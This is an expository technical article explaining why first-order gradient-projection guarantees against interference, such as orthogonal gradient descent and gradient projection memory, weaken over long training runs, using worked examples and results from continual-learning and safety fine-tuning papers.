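# When first-order non-interference guarantees break down over many training steps

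## What a first-order guarantee promises and how it can fail

In machine learning, a first-order guarantee is a claim that an update to a neural network leaves a chosen behaviour unchanged because the linear part of the update's effect on that behaviour is zero. This protected behaviour may be a language model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, its accuracy on a task it learned earlier, or its memory of facts that nobody meant to edit. Any unintended change in it is called interference. Engineers alter networks after the main training, usually to add a skill, and want to know beforehand that this will not damage something else. A first-order guarantee offers that assurance using some linear algebra on gradients, which takes little computation.

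The reasoning is exact for an infinitely small step. But training takes thousands of finite steps, and an effect too small to notice in the first one can become the largest by the end of training.

### Parameters, gradients and curvature

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Together they form a vector $\theta$, a point in a space with one axis per parameter, and training traces a path through that space. A loss $L$ measures how badly the network does on some data. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, is the vector of its slopes along each axis and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. If $\eta$ is so small that the steps merge into a smooth curve, the path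 is called a gradient flow, and time along it, $t$, is the number of steps times $\eta$.

The gradient of a loss changes as the parameters move, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of university course notes, measures the curvature along a direction $v$ by $v^\top H v / v^\top v$, where a positive value means that the loss bends upwards along $v$. The curvature along each eigenvector of $H$ is its eigenvalue. Grosse observes that a typical Hessian during training has some large positive eigenvalues and a great many that are zero. Curvature therefore makes a short move raise the loss a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in a vast number of others. For a protected behaviour, the few high-curvature directions form the sensitive subspace.

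A second matrix does the same job for a model's outputs. A language model produces a probability distribution over possible next words, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Because zero is its minimum, the divergence has no slope there, and its leading term is quadratic. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, it is about $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, as derived in *Fisher information*, a page from Princeton University. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Hennig and Balles, 2019) identifies $F$ as the Hessian of the KL divergence. Computing $F$ requires only sample inputs and the model's own output probabilities, not correct answers, which is useful when the goal is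 to preserve the model's current behavior.

Projecting an update means removing its component in a chosen subspace. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projected gradient is $g - VV^\top g$, which is orthogonal to (has zero dot product with) every vector in that subspace. The null space of a matrix is the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero, so moving an input along them does not change the matrix's output.

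### What orthogonality removes

Let $U$ be the protected loss, $\theta_0$ the parameters before the update and $\Delta$ the total change. Taylor's theorem gives

$$U(\theta_0+\Delta) = U(\theta_0) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta + \text{(terms of third order and above)},$$

with $g$ and $H$ the gradient and Hessian of $U$ at $\theta_0$. An update orthogonal to $g$ makes the linear term $g^\top\Delta$ vanish. Everything to the right of it stays.

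One example comes from unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model. The method in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) takes the gradient that would erase the unwanted material and removes its component along the gradient of a "retain" loss, which stands for everything the model should keep. By the paper's derivation, the retain loss then changes by $\tfrac12\eta^2 \tilde g^\top H \tilde g$ plus smaller terms, where $\tilde g$ is the projected gradient. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) state the general result in a proposition about "first-order safety", which says that after the projection, an old task's loss changes by $O(\eta^2)$, or at most a constant times the square of the learning rate.

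A step a hundred times shorter does ten thousand times less of this leftover damage. Over a whole run, though, the total can far exceed the damage from one step multiplied by the number of steps. Suppose the protected loss has curvature $h$ along some direction, and training takes 10,000 steps of length 0.0001, all in that direction. Taken from the starting point, each step would raise the loss by $\tfrac12 h \times 10^{-8}$, and multiplying by 10,000 gives $\tfrac12 h \times 10^{-4}$. But the whole path has length 1 and raises the loss by $\tfrac12 h$, which is 10,000 times more. This happens because the protected gradient changes along the way. After a displacement $\Delta$ it is roughly $g + H\Delta$ instead of $g$, so steps that had no first-order effect at $\theta_0$ now raise the loss to first order.

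The strength of the guarantee also depends on which quantity the method differentiates. A behaviour that the network has learned well sits near a minimum of its own loss, where $g$ is close to zero. Cosentino (2026) points out in *PLATE* that the effect of a small update on the loss then depends mainly on the quadratic term. Requiring updates to be orthogonal to the gradient of this loss therefore gives almost no protection, because every update is orthogonal to a zero vector. To protect a well-trained behaviour, a method has to use something other than this gradient.

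A first-order guarantee can apply to the network's outputs. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD), which Farajtabar and colleagues published in 2020 for training on several tasks in turn, stores the gradients of the outputs on old examples and keeps new updates orthogonal to them. In the wording of *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026), the projected step leaves the protected outputs "unchanged to first order". Near a good fit, the loss curves upwards because the outputs move away from their correct values, so if the outputs do not change to first order, the loss does not change to second order either. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning* that, at a minimum of the old loss, an update that meets OGD's constraint also satisfies $\Delta^\top H \Delta = 0$. To conclude that forgetting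 is zero, they must also assume that the solutions to successive tasks lie close together in parameter space.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested how accurate a Taylor expansion of the old loss is at different distances between solutions. They used one small network, which learned five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the images rotated by a different fixed angle. They trained it by ordinary gradient descent without any projection and compared the rise in the old loss with the rise that the second-order expansion predicts. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the solutions were about 1.2 apart, the old loss rose by 0.30 on average, and the prediction was off by 0.15. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance was 8.2, the rise was 2.26, and the error was 1.55. The error was therefore half the actual rise at the shorter distance and about two thirds of it at the longer one. This is a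 toy network, and results varied widely between runs, but they give a rough idea of how quickly a Taylor expansion becomes unreliable.

Some protection against forgetting does not depend on a Taylor expansion. A layer of a network multiplies its input vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W\,h = 0$ for every input that the layer receives on the old data, the layer's output on that data stays the same. The next layer then receives the same input as before, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the final output. Cosentino proves that forgetting is then exactly zero. This holds for updates of any size and over any number of steps, but it requires knowing all of those inputs and enforcing the equation exactly. Several methods in use enforce the equation only approximately, on a sample of the inputs, but are described in the same terms as the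 exact version.

### Why alignment work leans on such claims

Alignment work, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, often requires changing one thing in a model that already behaves acceptably, and nobody can retest every behaviour after every change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a theorem on how harmless fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) can erode safety, despite a geometric argument that such updates should barely affect it. A random direction in $n$ dimensions has, on average, a share $d/n$ of its squared length inside any fixed subspace of $d$ dimensions. In a model with a billion parameters and 1,000 safety-sensitive directions, that share is one millionth, so an update made for an unrelated purpose should miss the sensitive subspace almost entirely. The theorem rests on two objections to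 this argument, that training updates are nothing like random directions and that the sensitive subspace changes during training.

Four families of methods depend on reasoning of this kind.

- Gradient projection, in continual learning (training on tasks one after another) and in safe fine-tuning, strips from each update the part that would disturb old tasks or refusals.
- Influence functions estimate how a model's outputs would change after a slight change to its training data, so a training example with no first-order effect on a behaviour counts as irrelevant to it.
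- Task arithmetic treats the weight change from a round of fine-tuning as a vector that one can add to a model or subtract from it, on the assumption that other skills stay put.
- Knowledge editing rewrites single facts by small changes to weight matrices, chosen so that the inputs associated with other facts still produce the same outputs.

The subtraction in task arithmetic shows that a supposedly small change to a model's weights can be far from infinitesimal. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* describes a baseline unlearning method that trains the model on the unwanted material until it overfits, records the change in weights, and then moves the original model's weights by the same amount in the opposite direction.

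### A worked example with two parameters

Two parameters are enough to see the main ways in which a first-order guarantee gives out. Let them be $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero. The training loss is

$$L(x,y) = -x + c\,xy,$$

so training wants to increase $x$, and the small constant $c$ makes the two parameters interact. The protected loss is

$$U(x,y) = \tfrac12 \lambda y^2,$$

which depends on $y$ alone. A large $\lambda$ means that the protected behaviour is fragile. The sensitive subspace is the $y$ axis, and $x$ is perfectly safe.

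The gradient of the training loss is $(-1 + cy,\; cx)$. At the origin this is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step goes straight along $x$ and is exactly orthogonal to the sensitive direction. A check at this point finds no problem at all. But once $x$ is positive the second component, $cx$, is no longer zero, and descent begins to push $y$ downwards. Along the gradient flow $x \approx t$, hence $y$ falls at a rate of about $ct$, and

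$$y \approx -\tfrac12 c t^2, \qquad U \approx \tfrac18 \lambda c^2 t^4 .$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$ the damage is 0.125 at $t=1$ and 2.0 at $t=2$. Twice the training does sixteen times the harm. (The exact solution of the flow, with $y = -(\cosh ct - 1)/c$, gives 2.01 at $t=2$, so the approximation is fine here.)

This is curvature coupling: the curvature of the training loss turns a path that starts out orthogonal towards the sensitive subspace. In any number of dimensions the gradient flow begins as

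$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 = -t\,g_L + \tfrac{t^2}{2} H_L\, g_L + O(t^3),$$

where $g_L$ and $H_L$ are the gradient and Hessian of the training loss; Springer and colleagues build their analysis on this expansion. A check on the first update sees $g_L$. The turning comes from $H_L g_L$, and a clean result for the one implies nothing about the other.

Shorter steps do not reduce the damage, because they only follow the same curve more closely. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes 100 steps to reach $t=1$, and the damage is 0.1225. With a learning rate of 0.001, it takes 1,000 steps, and the damage is 0.1248.

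Projection does help. If the training procedure removes the $y$ component from every update, $y$ and $U$ stay at zero throughout training. This slows learning only slightly, since at $t=2$ the projected run has lowered the training loss by 2.00, compared with 2.05 without the projection. The projection in this example never changes, but because it is exact and acts on every step, it cancels any component that curvature coupling produces. A fixed projection of this kind can therefore fail only for some other reason. This differs from the claim by Springer and colleagues that curvature coupling inevitably bends the trajectory back unless someone keeps updating the projection.

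#### A sensitive direction that turns

Keep the training loss and the projection, and change only the protected loss, to

$$U(x,y) = \tfrac12 \lambda (y - kx^2)^2, \qquad k = 0.05 .$$

At the origin this is indistinguishable, to second order, from the old one. The gradient is zero, the curvature is $\lambda$ along $y$ and zero along $x$, and anyone who computed the sensitive subspace there would again find the $y$ axis. The fixed projection therefore removes $y$ as before, $y$ stays at zero and $x$ advances at unit speed. Yet now

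$$U = \tfrac12 \lambda k^2 t^4,$$

which is 0.125 at $t=1$ and 2.0 at $t=2$, the same damage as with no projection in the first case.

The protected loss is zero only on the parabola $y = kx^2$, which curves away from the path as the path continues straight along the $x$ axis. The sensitive direction at a point on the $x$ axis is $(-2kx,\, 1)$. By $x=2$ it has turned through about 11 degrees, so motion along $x$ now has a component in the sensitive direction. A monitor that tracks only movement along the original sensitive direction misses this rotation of the sensitive subspace, because it reads exactly zero throughout while the behaviour deteriorates.

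A fixed projection can even cause the damage. If the sign of $c$ is reversed, the unprojected path bends upwards along the parabola, $y \approx 0.05t^2$. By $t=2$, training does damage of about 0.0002 without the projection and 2.0 with it. The signs were chosen to produce this result, and nothing suggests that real losses behave this way. But the example shows that removing the sensitive component is safe only where that component is up to date.

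Springer and colleagues bound how fast the subspace can rotate by applying a standard result on perturbed matrices to the Fisher matrix. The rotation is at most $2L_F/\Lambda$ times the distance the parameters have moved, where $L_F$ is the rate at which the Fisher matrix changes as the parameters move, and $\Lambda$ is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue that counts as sensitive and the largest that does not. In the example, the bound is roughly 0.2 per unit of distance, and the true rate is 0.1. If the eigenvalues fall off gradually, with no clear break between sensitive and safe, $\Lambda$ is small and the bound allows fast rotation.

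#### A projection that leaks

Suppose the sensitive direction for the protected loss $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$ is estimated from data as $(0.05,\, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, an error of about three degrees. Removing the component along the estimated direction from a step of $(1, 0)$ leaves a step with a $y$ component of about $-0.05$. The original step was harmless because it had no $y$ component, so the faulty projection introduced the leak.

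With a leak of $\varepsilon$ per unit of time, $y$ grows as $\varepsilon t$ and the damage is $\tfrac12 \lambda \varepsilon^2 t^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that makes 0.125 at $t=1$ and 0.5 at $t=2$. Leakage grows with the square of time and curvature coupling with the fourth power, so leakage is ahead early and coupling overtakes it. The two are equal when $\varepsilon t = \tfrac12 c t^2$, that is, at

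$$t = 2\varepsilon / c .$$

Here that is $t=1$. For shorter runs, the leaky projection does more harm than no projection; for longer ones it is worth having.

| Protected loss | Projection | Damage | At $t=1$ | At $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$ | none | $\tfrac18\lambda c^2t^4$ | 0.125 | 2.0 |
| $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$ | fixed, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12\lambda(y-kx^2)^2$ | fixed, exact at the start | $\tfrac12\lambda k^2t^4$ | 0.125 | 2.0 |
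| $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$ | fixed, off by 0.05 radians | $\tfrac12\lambda\varepsilon^2t^2$ | 0.125 | 0.5 |

In practice, all projections leak to some degree. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025), a continual-learning method for models that handle both images and text, shows how this happens. For each layer, the method adds up products of the old tasks' activations (the vectors that the layer received as input) into a matrix, and uses the null space of that matrix as the safe set of directions. The null space is exact when the matrix's smallest singular values are exactly zero. Otherwise, the method treats singular values below a threshold as zero, deliberately accepting some leakage because a strict rule would leave the new task too few directions to learn in.

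Cosentino turns this into a lower bound. If the permitted updates allow any first-order drift $\varepsilon$ in the old outputs per unit of movement, then, under a mild condition linking the loss's curvature to that drift, some permitted update of length $\rho$ raises the old loss by at least a constant times $\rho^2\varepsilon^2$, up to terms of order $\rho^3$. Training may not follow this worst-case direction, but the bound shows that near-orthogonality gives a weaker guarantee than exact orthogonality.

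### How small leaks add up

The example assumed a leak that always points the same way. Whether that is realistic makes an enormous difference over a long run, and the arithmetic is short. Let $N$ updates each leak a vector $v_i$ of length $\varepsilon$ into the sensitive subspace. The squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i^\top v_j .$$

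If all the leaks point the same way, every cross term equals $\varepsilon^2$ and the sum has length $N\varepsilon$. If their directions are independent and random, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves an average squared length of $N\varepsilon^2$ and a typical length of $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. After 10,000 updates, the total length is $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$ in the aligned case and about $100\,\varepsilon$ in the random one. Damage is proportional to the square of the length, so it is about 10,000 times greater in the aligned case.

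Even slight agreement between leaks can make their total much larger than the random estimate. If the average cosine between pairs is just 0.01, the squared length of the total is about $\varepsilon^2(N + 0.01N^2)$. After 10,000 updates, the total is roughly 1,000 times as long as a single leak, ten times the random estimate. Successive gradients are likely to agree more than this when they come from one dataset and serve the same goal. The $\sqrt N$ estimate seems a better fit for a long series of unrelated changes, such as edits to separate facts, though even those updates pass through the same few weight matrices.

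### After the projection, and outside the sample

The two-parameter example used plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divide the step by its square root, so parameters with small gradients get larger steps relative to their gradients. Many methods routinely pass their projected gradient to such an optimiser. *Beyond Retention* (2026), for instance, computes an "interference-free gradient" for a language model and passes it to a standard optimiser such as AdamW.

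The division can undo the projection in two ways, the simpler of which is geometrical. Suppose the sensitive direction is the diagonal $(1,1)$ and a correctly projected update is $(1,-1)$. If the optimiser halves the second coordinate, the update becomes $(1,-0.5)$, which is no longer orthogonal to the diagonal. AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, also acts after the projection, so the projection doesn't constrain it.

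*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the other way the guarantee can fail. Some methods weaken the gradient in protected directions by a factor $1-\alpha$ instead of removing it. Adam divides the step by a running average of gradient size, which also shrinks in those directions, so the step is inflated by $1/(1-\alpha)$. In the idealised case the two factors cancel and the protection disappears. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the predicted inflation is 2.0, and the paper reports a measured value of 2.14 in a language model with 256 million parameters. For the same reason, even a small gradient left in a protected direction is dangerous when it lies along a single coordinate, because Adam tends to rescale a small but steady gradient to a step of ordinary size, although a gradient of exactly zero stays zero.

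Their experiments suggest that this can matter a great deal. On a hard sequence of eight text domains with heavy overlap, four projection methods ended with forgetting scores between 12.5 and 12.8, against 13.2 for a model with no protection. The score fell to 9.4 when Hu and colleagues computed the running average from the raw gradient, kept the projected gradient for the direction of the step, and adjusted the projection strength during training. Without the strength adjustment, the score was 14.1, worse than with no protection, so changing the optimiser was not enough on its own. The projection methods did reasonably well on an easier benchmark, which may be why the problem went unnoticed. Hu and colleagues offer the cancellation as a diagnostic, not as an exact theorem about Adam. Another projection method, *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026), remained effective under AdamW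 in its own tests. According to its appendix, however, coordinate-wise rescaling and finite steps leave an error, and the method comes with no claim of "exact global preservation for arbitrary trajectories".

A first-order guarantee also depends on the data used to build the projection. The proposition of Singh and colleagues covers only old tasks whose gradients lie in the stored subspace, and the exact layerwise result covers only inputs whose activations were recorded. A protected behaviour such as "refuses dangerous requests" applies to an unlimited set of prompts, but a sample of them yields a limited number of directions. Springer and colleagues, for example, estimated their Fisher matrices from gradients on 100 safe completions, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions. If every completion contributes one gradient, such a matrix has rank at most 100, so at least 3,996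 directions will look perfectly flat whether or not they are. That was enough to see whether a few directions dominate, which was their purpose, but a projection built from such a matrix would permit movement in every direction that the sample failed to reveal. Unlike curvature coupling, this gap is present from the first step, because an update can be exactly orthogonal to every stored direction and still have a large first-order effect on a prompt outside the sample.

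The cases in the following sections show interference returning by these routes:

- curvature coupling, where the training loss bends an initially orthogonal path towards the sensitive subspace;
- rotation, where the sensitive subspace turns and the projection stays where it was;
- leakage through a projection that is only approximate;
- an optimiser that alters the update after the projection;
- protected inputs that nobody sampled.

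## Orthogonal gradients in continual learning

The main obstacle in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen observed in 1989 that a network often loses much of what it has learned when it trains on something new. The network usually has no access to data from earlier tasks, so gradient descent computes each step from the current task's data alone, without correcting for the step's effect on earlier tasks.

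The network may well have enough capacity to learn all the tasks. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on five versions of the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After the fifth version, its accuracy on the first was 60.6%, while an identical network that kept access to the old data throughout reached 93.2%.

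Continual learning is a convenient place to test first-order guarantees because the protected behaviour is accuracy on an old task, which researchers can measure again at the end of training.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

The remedy that Farajtabar and colleagues proposed, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), works as follows.

1. Train on the first task as usual, ending at parameters $\theta_A$.
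2. Take a sample of that task's examples. For each one, compute the gradient of the network's output (its score for the correct class) with respect to the parameters, and store it.
3. Make the stored gradients perpendicular to one another with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its components along the earlier ones. Call the results $v_1, v_2, \dots$
4. For each batch of the new task, compute the loss gradient $g$ and remove its component along every stored vector: $$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{v_i^\top g}{v_i^\top v_i}\, v_i .$$
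5. Update the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \tilde g$, and go back to step 4 until the new task is learned.
6. Add the new task's own output gradients to the store.

Unless the projection has removed all of $g$, a short enough step along $-\tilde g$ still lowers the new loss, because $\tilde g^\top g = \|\tilde g\|^2 > 0$.

The weak point is in step 2, because the stored gradients were computed at $\theta_A$ and the network leaves $\theta_A with its first update. Each update should ideally be orthogonal to the old output gradients at the current parameters, but computing those requires the old data, which is no longer available, so Farajtabar and colleagues use the stored gradients instead. They argue that a large network has a solution to both tasks close to $\theta_A$, where the gradients have barely changed. They also warn that large learning rates make OGD worse, because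 a large update is more likely to leave this neighbourhood, and they set theirs to 0.001.

With 200 stored gradients per task, accuracy on the first shuffled version ended at 79.5%, so OGD recovered a little more than half of the accuracy that plain training had lost.

### Why OGD does not forget in the linear regime

Stale gradients would do no harm if a network's gradients never changed. In the linear regime they don't. There, the output on an input $x$ is exactly its first-order expansion around the starting parameters,

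$$f(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \phi(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla f(x;\theta_0),$$

so the output gradient is $\phi(x)$ wherever the parameters go. Suppose that $\phi(x)$ is in OGD's store. Every later update is orthogonal to it, and so is the sum of any number of updates. The output on $x$ changes by $\phi(x)^\top$ times that sum, which is zero.

The first-order argument is exact here because there are no higher-order terms. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) states as a theorem that training on any number of later tasks leaves the outputs on all stored examples unchanged. With unlimited memory, the stored examples include all the old training data.

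Researchers usually describe this regime with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the dot product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ of the output gradients for two inputs. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Real layers have finite width, so how much the kernel changes has to be measured.

Bennani and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they varied the width of the hidden layers and measured how much accuracy fell on the examples whose gradients they had stored. It fell less in wider networks, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Since every measured example had a stored gradient, missing samples cannot explain the drop in accuracy in the narrow networks.

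Second, they compared OGD with OGD+, a variant that also keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of each task. The table gives average forgetting, in percentage points of accuracy lost. On CUB200, a dataset of 200 classes, they trained only a small classifier on top of frozen features.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Parameters per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
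| Permuted MNIST | 15 | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 15 | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 | 10 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

On Rotated MNIST, refreshing the gradients removed half of the forgetting. The sensitive subspace rotated in a real network, so the directions that mattered at the end of one task were not quite the right ones a few tasks later. However, the published OGD+ algorithm adds the recomputed gradients to the old ones without discarding any, so some of the gain could come from protecting more directions.

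In the two lower rows, the networks have many parameters per example, so the kernel should hardly move. Refreshing the gradients indeed made no difference, yet the networks still forgot 13 to 21 points. Something other than stale gradients caused this forgetting, most likely the limited store, since the theorem covers only stored examples.

### How much two tasks overlap

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2021) derives exactly which tasks interfere in the linear regime when gradients are not projected. If the rows of a matrix $\Phi_A$ are the output gradients of the examples from the old task A, then training on task B changes the outputs on those examples by $\Phi_A(\theta_B-\theta_A)$. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters only along combinations of B's output gradients, so the old outputs change only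 to the extent that the two sets of gradients share directions.

The overlap matrix measures how much the subspaces spanned by two sets of gradients, $A$ and $B$, share directions. It is $V_A^\top V_B$, where the columns of $V_A$ form an orthonormal basis for the first subspace and those of $V_B$ form one for the second. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. If they are all zero, the two sets of gradients do not interfere to first order.

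However, overlap alone does not cause forgetting. Forgetting also depends on the residual, which is the difference between B's correct answers and what the network already predicts for them. If two tasks are identical, they overlap completely, but the residual is zero, so learning the second causes no forgetting. Forgetting is a risk when the new task depends on the same directions as the old one but needs different answers.

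For a series of tasks, Doan and colleagues bound the total forgetting by summing the squares of each task's contribution. This omits the cross terms, so it is safe only for a single later task. If $n$ tasks all push the old outputs the same way, the true total can be $n$ times the sum of squares, as with aligned leaks.

The analysis also suggested a better use of limited memory. OGD stores the gradients of randomly chosen examples. A variant called PCA-OGD computes gradients for a larger sample and stores only their top $d$ principal directions. In the linear regime, the remaining interference then depends on the largest singular value left out, $\sigma_{d+1}$, whereas with plain training it depends on the largest overall, $\sigma_1$. On Rotated MNIST, PCA-OGD matched OGD's accuracy with half the memory, and with equal memory it reduced forgetting from 16.5 to 11.7 points. The gain depends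 on a few directions accounting for most of the variation in the gradients. On Permuted MNIST, where the tasks have little structure in common, forgetting fell only from 9.7 to 9.1 points.

The same experiments included A-GEM (Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory), which has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to OGD. It stores old examples and recomputes their gradient at the current parameters, so the gradient is never out of date. But it uses the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero for examples the network has learned well.

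On Rotated MNIST, A-GEM did better than OGD, with 9.9 points of forgetting against 16.5. On Split CIFAR, A-GEM had 31.4 points of forgetting, compared with 8.3 for OGD and 22.7 for plain training. Doan and colleagues measured the kernel and found that it kept changing from task to task on the MNIST benchmarks but settled after the first task on Split CIFAR. This is consistent with the idea that recomputing gradients, as A-GEM does, helps most when the kernel changes. Kernel change probably doesn't fully explain the results, though, because OGD also did better than A-GEM on Split MNIST, which divides the digits among the tasks.

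### Gradient Projection Memory

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), which Saha, Garg and Roy published in 2021, closely resembles OGD but has a much stronger guarantee. It stores the inputs that each layer received on old examples, whereas OGD stores gradients.

OGD and GPM are the same for a single linear layer. The output $w^\top x$ has gradient $x$ with respect to $w$, so being orthogonal to the old output gradients means being orthogonal to the old inputs. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) shows that OGD, GPM and several similar methods all use the same projection for linear regression. OGD and GPM differ when there is more than one layer, because GPM applies the projection to each layer separately.

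Let $h$ be the vector that enters a layer with weight matrix $W$. The loss gradient with respect to $W$ is a sum of terms $\delta h^\top$, one per training example, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output before its nonlinearity. GPM multiplies the gradient on the right by $I - MM^\top$, where the columns of $M$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old inputs to this layer. The resulting update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W h = 0$ for every old input $h$.

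Cosentino proves that forgetting is exactly zero under this condition, and an induction over the layers shows why. Let $h_l$ be the input to layer $l$ on some stored example before the new training, and $\hat h_l$ the input to that layer on the same example afterwards. Each layer computes $h_{l+1} = \sigma(W_l h_l)$ for some nonlinear function $\sigma$.

- For the first layer, $\hat h_0 = h_0$, because both are the example itself.
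- If $\hat h_l = h_l$, then $(W_l + \Delta W_l)\hat h_l = W_l h_l + \Delta W_l h_l = W_l h_l$. Applying $\sigma$ gives $\hat h_{l+1} = h_{l+1}$.

The argument does not use derivatives or require the updates to be small, and the sum of any number of such updates still maps $h_l$ to zero. Exact GPM therefore does not rely on a first-order guarantee, even though it projects gradients, as OGD does.

The proof requires every trained parameter to be in a matrix that obeys the constraint. GPM therefore uses no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its output. Parts of a network that training doesn't change, such as a fixed normalisation step, don't affect the proof.

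This also shows why GPM's stored data doesn't go out of date as OGD's does. The output gradients that OGD stores depend on the weights of all the layers, so they become outdated as those weights change. The layer inputs that GPM stores would too, but its constraint keeps them fixed.

Lanzillotta and colleagues prove zero forgetting for GPM with a longer argument that depends on two conditions. The network must use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, as its nonlinearity. Its Hessian must also be block-diagonal, meaning that the second derivatives linking weights in different layers are all zero. They checked the second condition on a real network and found that it did not hold.

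Neither condition is necessary for the stored examples. The induction is an intermediate step in their proof, where they remark that the constraint "freezes the network activation vectors". With the activations frozen, the loss on those examples is constant over all permitted updates, so its derivatives of every order are zero in those directions, whatever the Hessian is elsewhere.

#### Truncated bases

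In practice, GPM is approximate. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a network with 50 units in each hidden layer on 60,000 images per task. Fifty linearly independent activation vectors from a hidden layer would span all its possible outputs, so protecting every direction they span would prevent any change to the next layer's weights. GPM therefore protects only the leading directions, which in their experiments were those holding 99% of the spectral energy (the sum of the squared singular values).

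Unlike exact GPM, truncated GPM has some leakage at every layer. If 1% of the inputs' total squared length lies outside the stored basis, a typical input has an unprotected component a tenth as long as the input itself. Each layer then passes a slightly altered vector to the next, so the next layer's stored inputs are not quite correct anymore.

Strong protection can also be undesirable. Peng and colleagues give the example of two regression tasks whose solution sets are parallel and never meet. A method that stays within the first task's solution set can't solve the second task, however long it trains. Checking in advance whether tasks share a solution is NP-hard in general.

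### The null-forgetting condition

OGD and GPM both start from the network's outputs or activations. One can also ask directly what an update must satisfy for the old loss to stay where it was. Lanzillotta and colleagues answer this under two assumptions:

- training on each task ends close to a minimum of that task's loss, so the gradient there is nearly zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues;
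- the solutions to all the tasks lie close together in parameter space.

Let $\Delta_t$ be the total parameter change from learning task $t$, and $H_o$ the Hessian of task $o$ at its own solution. For two tasks, forgetting is about $\tfrac12\Delta_2^\top H_1\Delta_2$. A third task brings in a cross term, $\Delta_2^\top H_1\Delta_3$. If the second task caused no forgetting, this term vanishes: a matrix without negative eigenvalues can only give $\Delta_2^\top H_1\Delta_2 = 0$ if $H_1\Delta_2 = 0$. Repeating the argument for each new task gives the null-forgetting condition,

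$$\Delta_t^\top \Big(\sum_{o<t} H_o\Big)\Delta_t = 0 .$$

Under the two assumptions, forgetting stays at zero if and only if every task's update satisfies this condition, meaning that the update changes the parameters only in directions where all the old losses are flat. The rank of the summed Hessian is roughly the number of directions that earlier tasks have used up.

The proof that OGD meets this condition treats the Hessian near a minimum as consisting entirely of products of output gradients. Lanzillotta and colleagues checked that approximation on their trained networks and found it fair but not close. The Hessian and its output-gradient part scored around 0.7 on a similarity scale where identical matrices score 1 and random ones score about 0.

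#### The Rotated-MNIST test

To see what happens when the second assumption fails, they trained the network on five rotations of MNIST, from −45 to 45 degrees, with four methods: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), OGD, GPM, and a method that enforces the null-forgetting condition directly by projecting out the leading eigenvectors of each old task's Hessian. The network had only 18,010 parameters, so they could compute the full Hessian. They ran each method at two learning rates.

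At a learning rate of 0.01, OGD and the Hessian projection had about as much forgetting as plain SGD, while GPM had little. At 0.00001, all three protective methods worked, and about equally well. With plain SGD, the task solutions were about 8.2 apart at the higher rate and 1.2 apart at the lower one.

This is the clearest case in this literature of a guarantee failing as the weights move further. The high-rate runs used the same network, tasks and projections, but their weights moved beyond the range where the stored derivatives were valid, and the protection almost disappeared. Only GPM, the one method whose argument does not depend on distance, kept its protection, even with a truncated basis and with forgetting measured on test images it had never stored.

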